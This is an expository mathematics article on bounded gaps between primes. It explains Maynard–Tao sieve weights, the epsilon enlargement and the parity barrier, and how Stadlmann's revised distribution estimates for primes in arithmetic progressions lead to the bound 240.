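Polymath could not go beyond 7/300 because of one kind of convolution, made up of five sequences each of length about x^0.2. These can be combined into two groups only with lengths near x^0.2 and x^0.8, or x^0.4 and x^0.6. The more balanced split has N = x^0.4, which Polymath's Type I estimate covers only if ω is at most 7/600. The Type III estimate does not apply, because at this level it requires three sequences with a combined length of at least x^0.9, and any three of these have a combined length of only about x^0.6.

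Stadlmann got past this limit in her 2023 paper, which she revised in 2025, by improving the Type I estimate. After the steps described above, the problem comes down to the sum

Σ_d | Σ_n Σ_y exp(2πi · u / (md)) |,

where u is an integer congruent to By/(n + Cd) modulo md, and B and C are fixed integers. The variable d has size Δ, n has size N, and y has size about Y = x^(8ω). There are about ΔNY terms, each of absolute value 1, and the proof needs to show that the whole sum is smaller than ΔN by a small power of x. The cancellation must therefore save slightly more than a factor of Y.

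Both proofs use the q-van der Corput process, which replaces the modulus md with the smaller modulus m. Polymath grouped the values of n by their remainder modulo d. For a given y, the part of each term that depends on this remainder is then constant within a group, so taking absolute values removes it. Cauchy–Schwarz then produces pairs of values of n from the same group. The diagonal pairs, whose two values are equal, contribute too much unless Δ is smaller than N/Y², but a larger Δ gives a better bound for the other pairs. The best compromise at N = x^0.4 leads to ω = 7/600.

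Polymath's argument treats each y separately and gets no cancellation from the sum over y. Stadlmann noticed that the part of each term modulo d depends on n and y only through y/n, so she grouped the pairs (n, y) by the value of y/n modulo d. This let her keep both sums inside the square when she applied Cauchy–Schwarz. Far fewer of the resulting terms are diagonal, and Δ can be as large as N/Y. At N = x^0.4 and ω = 1/80, Y is x^0.1, so the limit on Δ rises from x^0.2 to x^0.3.

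Deligne's bounds control the remaining terms as long as N is larger than x^(1/4+12ω), apart from small losses. With N = x^0.4, this allows any ω below 1/80, which gives the level 1/2 + 1/40. The change depends on the simple form of the fraction By/(n + Cd), which lets one identify the diagonal terms and handle the new congruence conditions by substitution.

The proof of 240 cannot use this estimate unchanged, because some of the moduli it needs have a prime factor as large as x^(1/4). Stadlmann points out that these are not even densely divisible, so she had to prove versions of the estimate with weaker conditions on the moduli.

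## How does a sieve force two primes into one tuple?

Estimates for primes in progressions do not directly give two primes that are close together. The link is a weighted count that Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım introduced, and every later proof has kept it. Take an admissible tuple h₁ < ... < h_k, and give each integer n between x and 2x a weight w(n) ≥ 0. The Goldston–Pintz–Yıldırım sum is

S = Σ w(n) · (P(n) − 1),

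where P(n) is the number of primes among n + h₁, ..., n + h_k. If P(n) is 0 or 1, then n contributes nothing positive to S. So if S is positive, P(n) must be at least 2 for some n in the range. If S is positive for every large x and every admissible k-tuple, DHL[k,2] follows.

In slides on the method, Maynard divides by the total weight, so the condition S > 0 means that the weighted average number of primes in the tuple is more than 1. With equal weights, the average is about k/log x, which tends to 0. If only those n for which all k numbers are prime had weight, the average would be k. But Kiran Kedlaya points out in the lecture notes *Bounded gaps between primes: outline* that proving the sum is positive would then require the prime tuples conjecture itself. A useful weight has to favour primes and still be simple enough to sum.

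The average can also be computed one position at a time, by adding up, for each i, the weights of those n for which n + h_i is prime. Nobody knows how to compute the corresponding sum over those n for which the numbers in two positions are both prime, a problem that Polymath describes as at least as hard as the twin prime conjecture.

### Weights built from divisors

The Möbius function μ(d) is 1 if d is a product of an even number of distinct primes, −1 if it is a product of an odd number of distinct primes, and 0 if the square of a prime divides d. It appears in the sum

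D(n) = Σ μ(d) f(log_x d),

which runs over the divisors d of n. Here log_x d is the logarithm of d to base x, and f is a smooth function that vanishes beyond some point below 1. If n is a prime larger than x, its divisors are 1 and n, and only d = 1 contributes, so D(n) = f(0).

Suppose instead that a small prime p divides n exactly once. The divisors of n then come in pairs d and pd, whose Möbius values have opposite signs, and each pair contributes

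μ(d) · (f(log_x d) − f(log_x d + log_x p)).

For x = 10^1000 and p = 7, log_x p is about 0.0008, so the two values of f nearly cancel. This cancellation tends to make D(n) small when n has small prime factors.

D(n) can be negative, so Selberg's sieve uses its square. With a separate divisor for each of the k numbers, this gives the Maynard–Tao weights:

w(n) = ( Σ μ(d₁)···μ(d_k) f(log_x d₁, ..., log_x d_k) )²,

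where the sum runs over all choices of divisors d₁ of n + h₁, d₂ of n + h₂, and so on. The weights of Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım are the special case in which f depends only on the sum of its k variables. Maynard uses a slightly different formula for convenience, but notes that weights of this form should give essentially the same results.

The proof also restricts n to one remainder modulo W, the product of all primes up to log log log x. Because the tuple is admissible, one can choose this remainder so that none of these primes divides any of the k numbers. W grows so slowly that it does not affect the sizes below.

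### Why the moduli stay below x^(1/2)

Expanding the square gives two divisors of each n + h_i, d_i from one copy of the sum and e_i from the other. Both divide n + h_i if and only if their least common multiple does. For example, a number is divisible by both 6 and 10 if and only if it is divisible by 30.

Now count those n for which n + h_k is prime. This prime is larger than any divisor the weight allows, so d_k and e_k must both be 1. The conditions on the other k − 1 numbers fix the remainder of n modulo

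q = lcm(d₁, e₁) · ... · lcm(d_{k−1}, e_{k−1}),

which leaves a count of primes in one arithmetic progression with modulus q. If f vanishes whenever its coordinates sum to more than 1/4, then the product of all the d_i is at most x^(1/4), and so is the product of all the e_i. Therefore q is at most x^(1/2). By stopping slightly short of 1/4, one keeps every modulus within the range of the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem. More generally, a level of distribution θ allows coordinate sums up to θ/2. The size of a modulus depends on a pair of points in the region where f lives, as Charton, Hong and colleagues, in *A new bound for small gaps between primes*, put it, so any enlargement of the region also has to deal with the new pairs.

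The total weight is easier to estimate because it involves no primes. An interval of length x contains x/q numbers from a progression with modulus q, with an error of at most 1. This is accurate enough if the moduli stay below x^(1−c) for some fixed c > 0. So in the total weight, the coordinate sums could go up to nearly 1/2 instead of 1/4. Polymath later used this larger range.

### From weights to integrals

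Let F be the function obtained by differentiating f once with respect to each of its k variables. Up to sign, F determines f, and the two sums depend on the integrals

I = ∫ F(t₁, ..., t_k)² dt₁···dt_k

J_i = ∫ ( ∫ F(t₁, ..., t_k) dt_i )² dt₁···dt_{i−1} dt_{i+1}···dt_k.

For large x, the total weight is close to C · I, and the weight of those n for which n + h_i is prime is close to C · J_i, with the same factor C. The weighted average number of primes is therefore close to (J₁ + ... + J_k)/I. One loses nothing by taking F symmetric, meaning that it stays the same when its variables trade places. Then all the J_i have the same value J, and the criterion for two primes is

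kJ/I > 1.

The derivative appears because each small prime factor replaces a value of f by the difference between two nearby values. When n + h_i is prime, d_i = 1 and so t_i = 0. Integrating F over t_i undoes the differentiation in that variable and gives the value at t_i = 0, which is why J_i contains an inner integral.

Suppose the tuple has one number (k = 1) and f falls linearly from 1 at t = 0 to 0 at t = 1/4. Ignoring the sign, F is 4 on this interval, so I = 4 and J = 1. The weighted average is 1/4, so n is prime a quarter of the time under these weights, compared with 1/log x of the time under equal weights.

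Increasing k does not help if each t_i is limited to its own fixed share of the range. If every t_i must be below 1/(4k), the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives J_i ≤ I/(4k), so the average is at most 1/4 however large k is. Goldston and Yıldırım's early version of these weights had a restriction of this kind. Maynard restricts only the sum t₁ + ... + t_k, so one coordinate can be large when the others are small.

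To compare results for different levels of distribution, one stretches the coordinates by a factor 2/θ, so that their sum can go up to 1. The region t₁ + ... + t_k ≤ 1 with all t_i ≥ 0 is called the unit simplex. This change multiplies I by (2/θ)^k, but J_i by (2/θ)^(k+1), because J_i has one more integration. So the average number of primes is θ/2 times the ratio on the unit simplex. Let M_k be the supremum of (J₁ + ... + J_k)/I over all functions F on the unit simplex. The criterion becomes

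M_k > 2/θ.

With the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem, this is the condition M_k > 4 mentioned earlier.

### Choosing the function

The simplest choice is F = 1 on the whole unit simplex. Its volume is 1/k!, so I = 1/k!. For J_k, suppose the other k − 1 coordinates sum to u. The inner integral is then 1 − u, and integrating its square gives J_k = 2/(k + 1)!. The ratio is therefore

kJ/I = 2k/(k + 1).

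This is below 2 for every k, so the constant function is not enough even if the primes have every level of distribution below 1. It corresponds, up to a constant factor, to f = (1 − t₁ − ... − t_k)^k, which gives the standard Selberg weights. Maynard observes that these weights just fail to prove bounded gaps under the Elliott–Halberstam conjecture.

Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım used a higher power of the same expression, which amounts to F = (1 − t₁ − ... − t_k)^l. The same calculation gives the ratio

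2k(2l + 1) / ((l + 1)(k + 2l + 1)).

With k = 7 and l = 1 this is 2.1, which is enough under the conjecture. For large l and much larger k it approaches 4 but never reaches it. Soundararajan proved that no function of t₁ + ... + t_k alone gives a value above 4, so the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem is not quite strong enough for these weights.

Functions of several variables have no such limit. Polymath proved that M_k grows like log k, and computed ratios for many values of k:

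| k | Ratio for F = 1 | Best ratio Polymath found | Upper bound on M_k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.333 | 1.38593 | 1.38630 |
| 5 | 1.667 | 2.00714 | 2.01180 |
| 10 | 1.818 | 2.54547 | 2.55843 |
| 50 | 1.961 | 3.93586 | 3.99187 |
| 53 | 1.963 | 3.98621 | 4.04665 |
| 54 | 1.964 | 4.00238 | 4.06425 |
| 100 | 1.980 | 4.46424 | 4.65169 |

### The barrier at k = 50

The upper bound in the table is k log k/(k − 1), and it has a short proof. Fix every coordinate except t_i, and let s be 1 minus their sum, so that t_i runs from 0 to s. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

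(∫ F dt_i)² ≤ ∫ dt_i/(s + (k − 1)t_i) · ∫ (s + (k − 1)t_i) F² dt_i.

The first integral on the right is log k/(k − 1), whatever s is. In the second, the factor in front of F² equals 1 − (t₁ + ... + t_k) + k·t_i. Adding these factors over i = 1, ..., k gives exactly k, because the terms with t₁, ..., t_k cancel. Hence

J₁ + ... + J_k ≤ (k log k/(k − 1)) · I.

This upper bound rules out k = 50 on the unit simplex. At k = 51 it is about 4.01, so k = 51, 52 and 53 remain possible, but Polymath's best ratio at k = 53 was below 4.

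### The epsilon enlargement

Polymath got past this barrier by allowing coordinate sums up to 1 + ε instead of 1. The slack mentioned above is enough to handle the total weight, but the sum over primes becomes difficult because two points near the new boundary can produce a modulus above x^θ.

To avoid such moduli, take those n for which n + h_i is prime, and split the divisor sum inside the square into two parts, a + b. Part a contains the terms in which the other k − 1 coordinates sum to less than 1 − ε, and part b contains the rest. Since b² is never negative,

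(a + b)² ≥ a² + 2ab.

Every product in a² and 2ab pairs a sum below 1 − ε with a sum of at most 1 + ε, so the total is less than 2, which corresponds to a modulus below x^θ. Only b² can contain larger moduli, and the proof can leave it out because it needs only a lower bound on the weight at primes. However, Stadlmann replaces the primes with a function that can be negative, so she has to subtract a penalty for b². The main contribution of 2ab is negligible because a and b come from almost separate parts of the region.

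The integral I now covers the simplex where the coordinates sum to at most 1 + ε, while J_i includes only points where the coordinates other than t_i sum to at most 1 − ε. This discards lines on which t_i had a range shorter than ε in the old simplex, and lengthens every remaining line by ε. The supremum of the new ratio is M_{k,ε}, and the criterion is M_{k,ε} > 2/θ. The Cauchy–Schwarz argument now gives a weaker upper bound, k log(2k − 1)/(k − 1), which is about 4.69 at k = 50, so it no longer rules out a proof for that k.

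With ε = 1/25, Polymath found a polynomial that gives

M_{50,1/25} > 4.0043.

In the original coordinates, the sums go up to 0.26 instead of 0.25, and J includes only points where the other 49 coordinates sum to at most 0.24. The weighted average number of primes among the 50 numbers is about 1.001. Because this exceeds 1, at least two of the numbers must be prime for some n, even though each is prime only about 2 percent of the time. *Lean formalization of bounded gaps between primes*, by Chen, Hariharan and colleagues, derives Maynard's bound of 600 from this criterion with k = 105 and ε = 0, and Polymath's bound of 246 with k = 50 and ε = 1/25.

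### Twelve, six and the parity problem

*Small gaps between almost-twin primes* (2024) recommends conditional results as a guide to the method's strengths and limits, because a stronger assumption about primes in progressions tests how far the sieve itself can go. Under the Elliott–Halberstam conjecture, θ can be arbitrarily close to 1, so the criterion is M_k > 2. Maynard proved that M₅ > 2, and the 5-tuple {0, 2, 6, 8, 12} is admissible, so the conjecture implies H1 ≤ 12. M₄ is at most 1.848, so the criterion fails for 4-tuples on the unit simplex.

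The epsilon enlargement does not help here, because pairs of points on the unit simplex already produce moduli close to x, which leaves the total weight no room for larger ones. The generalised Elliott–Halberstam conjecture solves this problem by extending the distribution estimate from primes to convolutions. In the total weight, Polymath can then leave one of the k numbers out of the modulus and treat it as they would a prime. If ε is below 1/(k − 1), every pair of points has at least one coordinate whose removal brings the modulus below x^θ.

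For k = 4, one can check the result by hand. Polymath take ε = 0.168 and F = 1 − 0.784(t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + t₄), which give I ≈ 0.0072800 and J ≈ 0.0036502, and hence 4J/I ≈ 2.0056. This exceeds 2, so the admissible tuple {0, 2, 6, 8} gives H1 ≤ 8.

For k = 3, the best ratio Polymath found in this way was 1.917. They therefore let the coordinates sum to as much as 3/2, provided that the integral of F over t_i is zero wherever the other two coordinates sum to more than 1 + ε. The sum over primes depends on F only through such integrals, so this condition removes the moduli that would be too large. They divided the region into 60 polyhedra, chose a polynomial of degree at most 3 on each, and obtained a ratio above 2. Under the generalised conjecture, every admissible triple therefore has infinitely many translates with two primes, and {0, 2, 6} gives H1 ≤ 6.

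The parity problem, which goes back to Selberg, prevents a sieve of this kind from proving a bound below 6. For twin primes, the sieve uses sums that count the n in an arithmetic progression, or only those for which a chosen one of n and n + 2 is prime. Suppose we keep only the n for which exactly one of n and n + 2 has an odd number of prime factors, counted with repetition, and give each of them double weight. Number theorists expect the two parities to behave like independent coin tosses, so these sums should stay essentially unchanged. But if n and n + 2 are both prime, each has exactly one prime factor, so both counts are odd and we have discarded n. A proof of twin primes that used only these sums would therefore also apply to the remaining set, which contains none.

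This construction doesn't work for three numbers, because two of them must have the same parity. Polymath adapted Selberg's argument to show that H(3) = 6 is the best bound a pure sieve argument can give. For pairs, the obstruction is visible in the integrals too. With k = 2, the generalised conjecture allows any ε below 1, and for ε between 1/3 and 1 the best ratio is

M_{2,ε} = (e(1 + ε) − 2ε)/(e − 1),

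where e ≈ 2.718 is the base of natural logarithms. As ε approaches 1, this approaches 2, the value that a proof of the twin prime conjecture would have to exceed.

Assuming the generalised conjecture, Polymath did prove a weaker result about twin primes. Either the twin prime conjecture is true, or every sufficiently large even number is within 2 of a sum of two primes, or both. Polymath looked for two primes among n, n + 2 and N − n, for a large N divisible by 6. If the two are n and n + 2, they are twin primes, and otherwise their sum is N or N + 2.

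### Why smooth moduli helped with three primes but not two

Polymath's estimate covers x^δ-smooth moduli up to x^(1/2+2ω), where 600ω + 180δ < 7. It lets the coordinates of F sum to as much as 1/4 + ω, but each coordinate must stay below δ so that no divisor has a prime factor above x^δ. To force m + 1 primes, the Goldston–Pintz–Yıldırım sum subtracts m instead of 1. After the coordinates are rescaled to sum to at most 1, the best ratio must exceed m/(1/4 + ω), and each coordinate must stay below δ/(1/4 + ω).

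For two primes, setting ω = 0.006 lowers the required ratio from 4 to 3.91. But δ must then be below 0.0189, so no rescaled coordinate can exceed 0.074. At k = 50, repeating the Cauchy–Schwarz argument with the factor 1/2 + 49t_i in place of s + 49t_i gives a ratio of at most 3.19, whereas Polymath reached 3.94 without the limit on the coordinates. The restriction therefore lowers the achievable ratio by at least 0.75, while the higher level lowers the required ratio by only 0.09.

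The same restriction matters much less when the tuple has many more numbers. Finding three primes with the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem requires a ratio above 8, which Polymath reached with k = 41,588. The function they used already vanishes when any coordinate exceeds about 0.089. With smooth moduli, they took ω ≈ 0.0054 and δ ≈ 0.0208, which lowers this limit only slightly, to 0.081, and lowers the required ratio to 7.83. Since M_k grows like log k, this small drop in the ratio reduces k by about 15 percent, to 35,410.

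At k = 50, a good function needs some large coordinates, so Stadlmann keeps the whole region that the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem allows and adds a thin layer beyond it. In that layer, she caps the sum of the large coordinates, meaning those above a small number δ.

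## Which distribution estimates had to be proved again for Stadlmann's region?

The published estimates of Zhang's type do not cover all the moduli from the outer edge of Stadlmann's region, because some of these are not densely divisible. An example, with δ = 0.028 as in her proof of 240, is a modulus near x^(1/2) that is the product of a prime near x^0.25, a prime near x^0.15 and an x^δ-smooth part near x^0.10. This modulus has no divisor between the smooth part, near x^0.10, and the smaller prime, near x^0.15. The gap is wider than a factor of x^δ, so the modulus is not x^δ-densely divisible.

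The same modulus does have a divisor near x^0.40, the product of its two large primes, and a proof that only needs a divisor of that size still works. Stadlmann went through five older estimates, identified the one, two or three divisors that each proof uses, and restated the results for every modulus that has those divisors, as Lemmas 3 to 7. In all of them the moduli go up to x^(1/2+2ω). The proof of the bound 240 uses ω = 0.003, so its moduli go up to x^0.506.

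### Three types of sum

The five estimates concern convolutions because the proof first splits the primes into convolutions. Let α be a sequence on numbers of size about M and β a sequence on numbers of size about N, where MN is about x and N = x^γ. The convolution of α and β is evenly spread if its sums over progressions are close to their expected values, on average over the moduli.

In a Type I sum, β is smooth, meaning that β(n) = ψ(n/N) for a smooth function ψ, while α can be almost any sequence of moderate size. The sum is easy to estimate when β is longer than the modulus, because β alone is then spread about equally over the remainders, but it becomes difficult when β is shorter.

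In a Type II sum, both sequences can be irregular, but β must have the Siegel–Walfisz property, meaning it is evenly spread over progressions with very small moduli. The estimate would be false without such a condition. For example, if α and β were both concentrated on numbers that leave remainder 1 when divided by 3, their convolution would be too. The primes of size about N have the Siegel–Walfisz property by the theorem of the same name.

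A Type III sum is a convolution of an irregular sequence with three smooth ones. Each smooth sequence has length between x^(1−2γ) and x^γ, and any two of them have combined length at least x^(1−γ). For example, when γ = 0.4, all three smooth sequences can have length x^(1/3). Each is then too short for the Type I estimate, and no grouping of them gives a factor of length between x^0.4 and x^0.6, where the Type II estimates apply.

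These labels differ slightly from those of Zhang and Polymath, who also use "Type I" for two irregular sequences of moderately different lengths. Stadlmann counts all sums with two irregular sequences as Type II. She has three estimates for them, IIa, IIb and IIc, which apply in turn as γ moves further below 1/2. The estimates for γ above 1/2 follow by exchanging α and β.

| Estimate | Source | Divisors that the modulus q must have | Inequalities |
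|---|---|---|---|
| Type I (Lemma 5) | Baker and Irving | r near N | 3γ > 1 + 12ω + 3δ |
| Type IIa (Lemma 3) | Polymath | r near N | 5γ > 2 + 24ω + 7δ; γ > 8ω + 3δ |
| Type IIb (Lemma 4) | Polymath | r near N; a divisor u of q/r near x^(1/2−γ−2ω) | 3γ > 1 + 24ω + 7δ; γ > 8ω + 3δ |
| Type IIc (Lemma 6) | Stadlmann, 2025 | r near N; a divisor u of q/r near x^(1−γ)/q; a divisor d₁ of r near r²x^(2−γ)/q⁴ | 4γ > 1 + 48ω + 16δ; γ > 32ω + 10δ; 2γ < 1 − 8ω − 4δ |
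| Type III (Lemma 7) | Polymath | r near x^(1/3+4δ/3−4ω/3) | 9γ < 4 − 28ω − 8δ |

Here "near" means no larger than the stated size and smaller by at most a factor of x^δ, up to factors of x^ε for arbitrarily small ε. The Type I entry covers γ up to 1/2. For γ between 1/2 and 1/2 + 2ω, r must be near x^(1−γ) and the inequality is 68ω + 14δ < 1. For γ above 1/2 + 2ω, there is no condition on the divisors.

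### What the old proofs use

Polymath state their estimates for multiply densely divisible moduli, which have divisors near every size. But the step that reduces a question about progressions to one about exponential sums uses only one factorisation q = rs, with r just below N. Stadlmann isolates this step as Lemma 8. The lemma applies to any collection of moduli that can each be written as rs, with r and s taken from two chosen sets and r near N. If certain exponential sums over these r and s are small enough, then the convolution is evenly spread for the whole collection.

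Stadlmann uses Lemma 8 for all the estimates except Type III and chooses the two sets differently each time. For Types I and IIa, r can be any number of the right size, and s needs no particular divisors. For IIb, s must be divisible by u. For IIc, r must also be divisible by d₁.

The remaining work is to find where the old proofs rely on having a choice of divisors. One such place comes early, when Polymath remove the very small primes, up to exp((log x)^(1/3)), from s. Stadlmann moves these primes into r. The product of the moved primes is at most exp((log x)^(2/3)), except for a few moduli whose contribution is negligible. This bound is smaller than x^ε, so r stays close to its required size.

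Another difference from Polymath's argument comes after the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality has produced a second copy of s, called s'. The two copies can have a common factor g, and Polymath then choose a divisor u whose size depends on g. This choice isn't possible when a modulus has only one suitable u. Stadlmann therefore fixes the size of u in advance, although removing the common factor may then make u up to g times smaller. This introduces extra powers of g into the later bounds, and she checks that the final inequalities still hold.

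Stadlmann also replaces the bound for exponential sums in two of the proofs. Polymath give two such bounds. They, like Baker and Irving, use the potentially stronger one, which requires another divisor of a convenient size. Stadlmann uses the other, which does not need this divisor. This may reduce the range of γ, but it simplifies the conditions on the moduli.

The original proofs take up more than 50 pages. Instead of repeating them, Stadlmann lists the changes, often by page number, and recommends reading her explanations alongside the three older papers. Charton and colleagues restate all five lemmas in their proof of the bound 212, and they add an assumption missing from her Type I estimate. For γ slightly above 1/2, the proof of that estimate swaps α and β and then applies the Type IIa estimate, so α must have the Siegel–Walfisz property in that range.

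### One proof from start to finish

The Type I estimate has the shortest proof. Let R and S be the sizes of r and s. Ignoring factors of x^ε, RS is at most x^(1/2+2ω) and R is at least x^(γ−δ).

As before, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality leaves pairs n and n' = n + ℓr, where ℓ is an integer of size at most about N/R, and for each pair m must lie in a single progression with modulus rss'. The size of this combined modulus is

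RS² = (RS)²/R ≤ x^(1+4ω−γ+δ).

It has to be smaller than x, which is why Lemma 8 requires γ > 4ω + δ.

The next step, completion of sums, rewrites the count of m in this progression as its expected value plus a sum of terms exp(2πi·hc/(rss')), where c is the remainder of m and the frequency h is a nonzero integer. About H = RS²/M frequencies matter, and since M is about x^(1−γ), H is at most x^(4ω+δ). The expected values combine to give the right total, by the Siegel–Walfisz property of β. In the other terms, c depends on the reciprocals of n and n + ℓr to the various moduli, so summing over n gives an exponential sum with about N terms. Without cancellation, the H frequencies together could exceed the expected value by a factor of H. The condition in Lemma 8 is therefore that each sum over n is, on average, smaller than N by slightly more than a factor of H.

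When β is smooth, the sum over n is at most about the square root of the combined modulus, apart from a small term that matters only when h shares a large factor with the modulus. So it is enough that

H · (RS²)^(1/2) < N.

Substituting H = RS²/M turns this into (RS²)^(3/2) < MN. Because MN is about x, the combined modulus RS² must be below x^(2/3). By the bound above, this holds if 1 + 4ω − γ + δ < 2/3, which rearranges to the inequality 3γ > 1 + 12ω + 3δ in the table.

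The proof of 240 uses ω = 0.003 and δ = 0.028. With these values and γ = 0.38, the combined modulus is at most x^0.66, so each sum over n is at most about x^0.33. There are at most x^0.04 frequencies, and the product of these bounds, about x^0.37, is smaller than N = x^0.38. The argument fails once γ drops below about 0.373. It uses no divisor of q other than r.

### Why Type II sums need more divisors

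If β is irregular, the sum over n also contains the unknown coefficients β(n)β(n + ℓr), so the bound for smooth sums does not apply. Using the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality a second time removes these coefficients, but it doubles some of the other variables and makes the combined modulus larger again. The three Type II estimates differ in how much the modulus is allowed to grow.

In Type IIa, the second step doubles h, s and s' together. The new modulus is r times four factors of size S, and the sum over n has to beat two sets of frequencies, so the condition becomes

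H² · (RS⁴)^(1/2) < N.

Inserting the sizes gives 5γ > 2 + 24ω + 7δ, so γ must be above 2/5 even when ω and δ are tiny. Polymath's version covered only values of γ within about 2ω of 1/2. Stadlmann noticed that the same proof works for smaller γ if γ is kept as a variable instead of being replaced by the lower limit of that range.

Type IIb uses the extra divisor u. Write s = uv, where v has size V. The second step now doubles only h and v, while u and s' stay shared between the two copies. The combined modulus shrinks from RS⁴ to RS²V, and the condition is

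H² · (RS²V)^(1/2) < N.

A smaller V makes this easier to satisfy. But if the two copies are h, v and h', v', the diagonal terms, where hv' = h'v, have no cancellation, and there are too many of them unless V is larger than H. The best choice is a V slightly above H, which leaves u with size about S/H, or x^(1/2−γ−2ω), as in the table. The divisor can miss its target by a factor of x^δ, and allowing for this changes the condition to 3γ > 1 + 24ω + 7δ.

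Type IIc starts in the same way and then applies the argument from Stadlmann's 2025 paper, in which she groups pairs (n, y) by the value of y/n. The variable y is the difference hv' − h'v, which has size about H², or x^(8ω). The proof also needs a factor d of the modulus, of size at most about N/H². Here that factor has to come from r, so r must have a divisor d₁ near N/H², and r/d₁ has size about H². The original theorem is for smooth moduli, which automatically have the required divisors r, u and d₁. Stadlmann shows that its proof uses smoothness only to find them.

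For Type III, Polymath complete the sums over all three smooth variables before they split the modulus q into two factors, so Lemma 8 is not needed. One error term grows like the square root of one factor's size, while another shrinks like its fourth root. The two terms roughly balance when that factor is near x^(1/3), and Stadlmann fixes it at that size. Polymath allow the size to vary, which would require the modulus to have divisors of many sizes.

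### How far down the Type II estimates reach

The proof of 240 needs Type II estimates for every γ from 2/5 to 1/2, because this range lets it work with the primes themselves. The inequalities give the following lower limits. The first column of numbers uses ω = δ = 0.008, the second uses the values for 240, and the third lets δ tend to 0 with ω = 1/80.

| Estimate | Lower limit for γ | ω = δ = 0.008 | ω = 0.003, δ = 0.028 | ω = 1/80, δ → 0 |
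|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type IIa | 2/5 + 24ω/5 + 7δ/5 | 0.450 | 0.454 | 0.460 |
| Type IIb | 1/3 + 8ω + 7δ/3 | 0.416 | 0.423 | 0.433 |
| Type IIc | the larger of 1/4 + 12ω + 4δ and 32ω + 10δ | 0.378 | 0.398 | 0.400 |

Type IIc also has an upper limit, γ < 1/2 − 4ω − 2δ. With ω = δ = 0.008, this limit is 0.452, just above the point where IIa begins, so IIa and IIc would cover the whole range. IIb would still be useful because it needs fewer divisors than IIc. With the values used for the bound of 240, IIc stops at 0.432 and IIa begins at 0.454, and only IIb covers the range between them.

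In the last column, both lower limits for Type IIc are exactly 2/5:

1/4 + 12/80 = 32/80 = 2/5.

The estimate reaches 2/5 for every ω below 1/80 if δ is small enough. The moduli go up to x^(1/2+2ω), so the limit ω = 1/80 gives the exponent 1/2 + 1/40 in Stadlmann's theorem for smooth moduli.

The proof of 240 stays far below that exponent, at 1/2 + 0.006, but the newer estimate allows it to use a larger δ. With only IIa and IIb, reaching γ = 2/5 with ω = 0.003 would require 24ω + 7δ to be below 0.2, so δ could be at most about 0.018. Type IIc allows any δ below 0.0285, and Stadlmann takes 0.028. With a larger δ, fewer coordinates in the sieve region count as large, and only the large ones are subject to the caps on their sum. The smaller δ would come with a looser condition on the factorisation, so the inequalities alone don't settle whether it would also have been enough for 240, and Stadlmann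 doesn't test this.

The other two estimates have wider margins. With the values used to prove the bound of 240, the Type I estimate works from γ = 0.373 upwards, but Stadlmann uses it only from 0.38. The Type III estimate works up to 0.410, and she needs it only up to 0.4.

### From divisors to caps on the large coordinates

Proposition 3 connects the sieve region, which limits the sizes of coordinates, to the lemmas, which require divisors near particular sizes. Every modulus is a product of some rough factors, each at least x^δ, and an x^δ-smooth part. To build a divisor of a given size, one can multiply some of the rough factors without going over the target, then multiply by small primes from the smooth part until the product is within a factor of x^δ of the target. This works if the remaining rough factors also fit into the other factors of the modulus.

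The proposition therefore replaces each estimate with a packing condition on the exponents of the rough factors, written as powers of x. For every list of exponents that the region allows, there must be a way to divide the list into groups so that the sum in each group stays below a given capacity. Three further inequalities ensure that the estimates cover the required ranges of γ. None of these conditions involves primes or exponential sums.

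In the region for 240, the caps on the large coordinates of a point are B = 0.15 for the sum of one or two coordinates above δ, and B = 0.17 for the sum of three or more. A modulus comes from two points, so the exponents of its rough factors add up to at most 0.34. Here are the capacities for ω = 0.003 and δ = 0.028:

| Condition | Estimate | Capacities of the groups |
|---|---|---|
| A | Type I | 0.380 and 0.155 |
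| B | Type IIa | 0.454 and 0.061 |
| C | Type IIb | 0.423, 0.040 and 0.047 |
| D | Type IIc | at least 0.320 and 0.071, plus two smaller groups |
| E | Type III | 0.382 and 0.158 |

Conditions A, B, C and E hold because the largest group in each has a capacity above 0.34, so all the rough factors can go into it together.

Condition D is harder to meet, because q has to split into four factors: d₁, u, v and r/d₁. If q is x^(1/2+2ω₀), with ω₀ between 0 and ω, their capacities are as follows, apart from tiny losses:

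- γ − 2δ − 8ω₀ for d₁
- 1/2 − γ − 2ω₀ for u
- 4ω₀ + δ for v
- 8ω₀ for r/d₁

(The paper labels the last bound as part of the third group, but it belongs to the fourth.) These add up to 1/2 + 2ω₀ − δ, slightly less than the exponent of q. In the estimates with a single divisor r, the two capacities add up to between 0.515 and 0.540, which is more than the exponent of q, so those estimates are less restrictive.

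Most of the difference comes from having to divide r again. At γ = 0.4, r could hold rough factors whose exponents add up to nearly 0.4, but d₁ can hold only 0.32. Of the missing 0.08, 0.056 is the allowance 2δ for divisors that miss their targets, and 0.024 is the space set aside for r/d₁. The groups for v and r/d₁ add little. For a modulus close to x^(1/2), the capacity for v falls to just under δ and the capacity for r/d₁ to about 0, so neither group can hold a rough factor, which has exponent at least δ. The condition must also hold for every ω₀ and for every γ from 0.4 to about 0.423, because the required sizes of u and d₁ change with both.

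Stadlmann checks condition D by hand, using only d₁ with capacity 0.32 and u with capacity 0.07. If one of the two points has at most two large coordinates, the exponents add up to at most 0.15 + 0.17 = 0.32, so all the rough factors fit into d₁. Otherwise, each point has at least three large coordinates, with sum at most 0.17. The smallest large coordinate between the two points is then between 0.028 and 0.057, so it fits into u. The others add up to at most 0.312 and fit into d₁.

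This check is stricter than it needs to be because it uses the minimum capacities of d₁ and u together, although the first occurs at γ = 0.4 and the second near γ = 0.423. Larger caps would satisfy the exact condition in some cases, and Stadlmann describes how to search for them by computer. The search takes lists of exponents that are multiples of a small step, tests every way of dividing each list into groups, and leaves enough room in the capacities to cover the lists in between. A smaller step gives better caps but takes longer. When Charton and colleagues optimised the parameters for their bound of 212, the limiting constraint again came from Type IIc.

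## Why does the proof replace the primes by a smaller function?

The proof of the 240 bound doesn't need a smaller function. Stadlmann states her sieve for any suitable function that never exceeds the prime indicator, which is 1 at primes and 0 elsewhere, but she then uses the prime indicator itself. The general version matters for stronger bounds because her Type II estimates only just reach down to γ = 2/5. With slightly larger values of ω or δ, the estimates would stop above 2/5 and miss some convolutions of five sequences of length about x^(1/5), so she could no longer prove that the primes are evenly spread over the moduli she needs.

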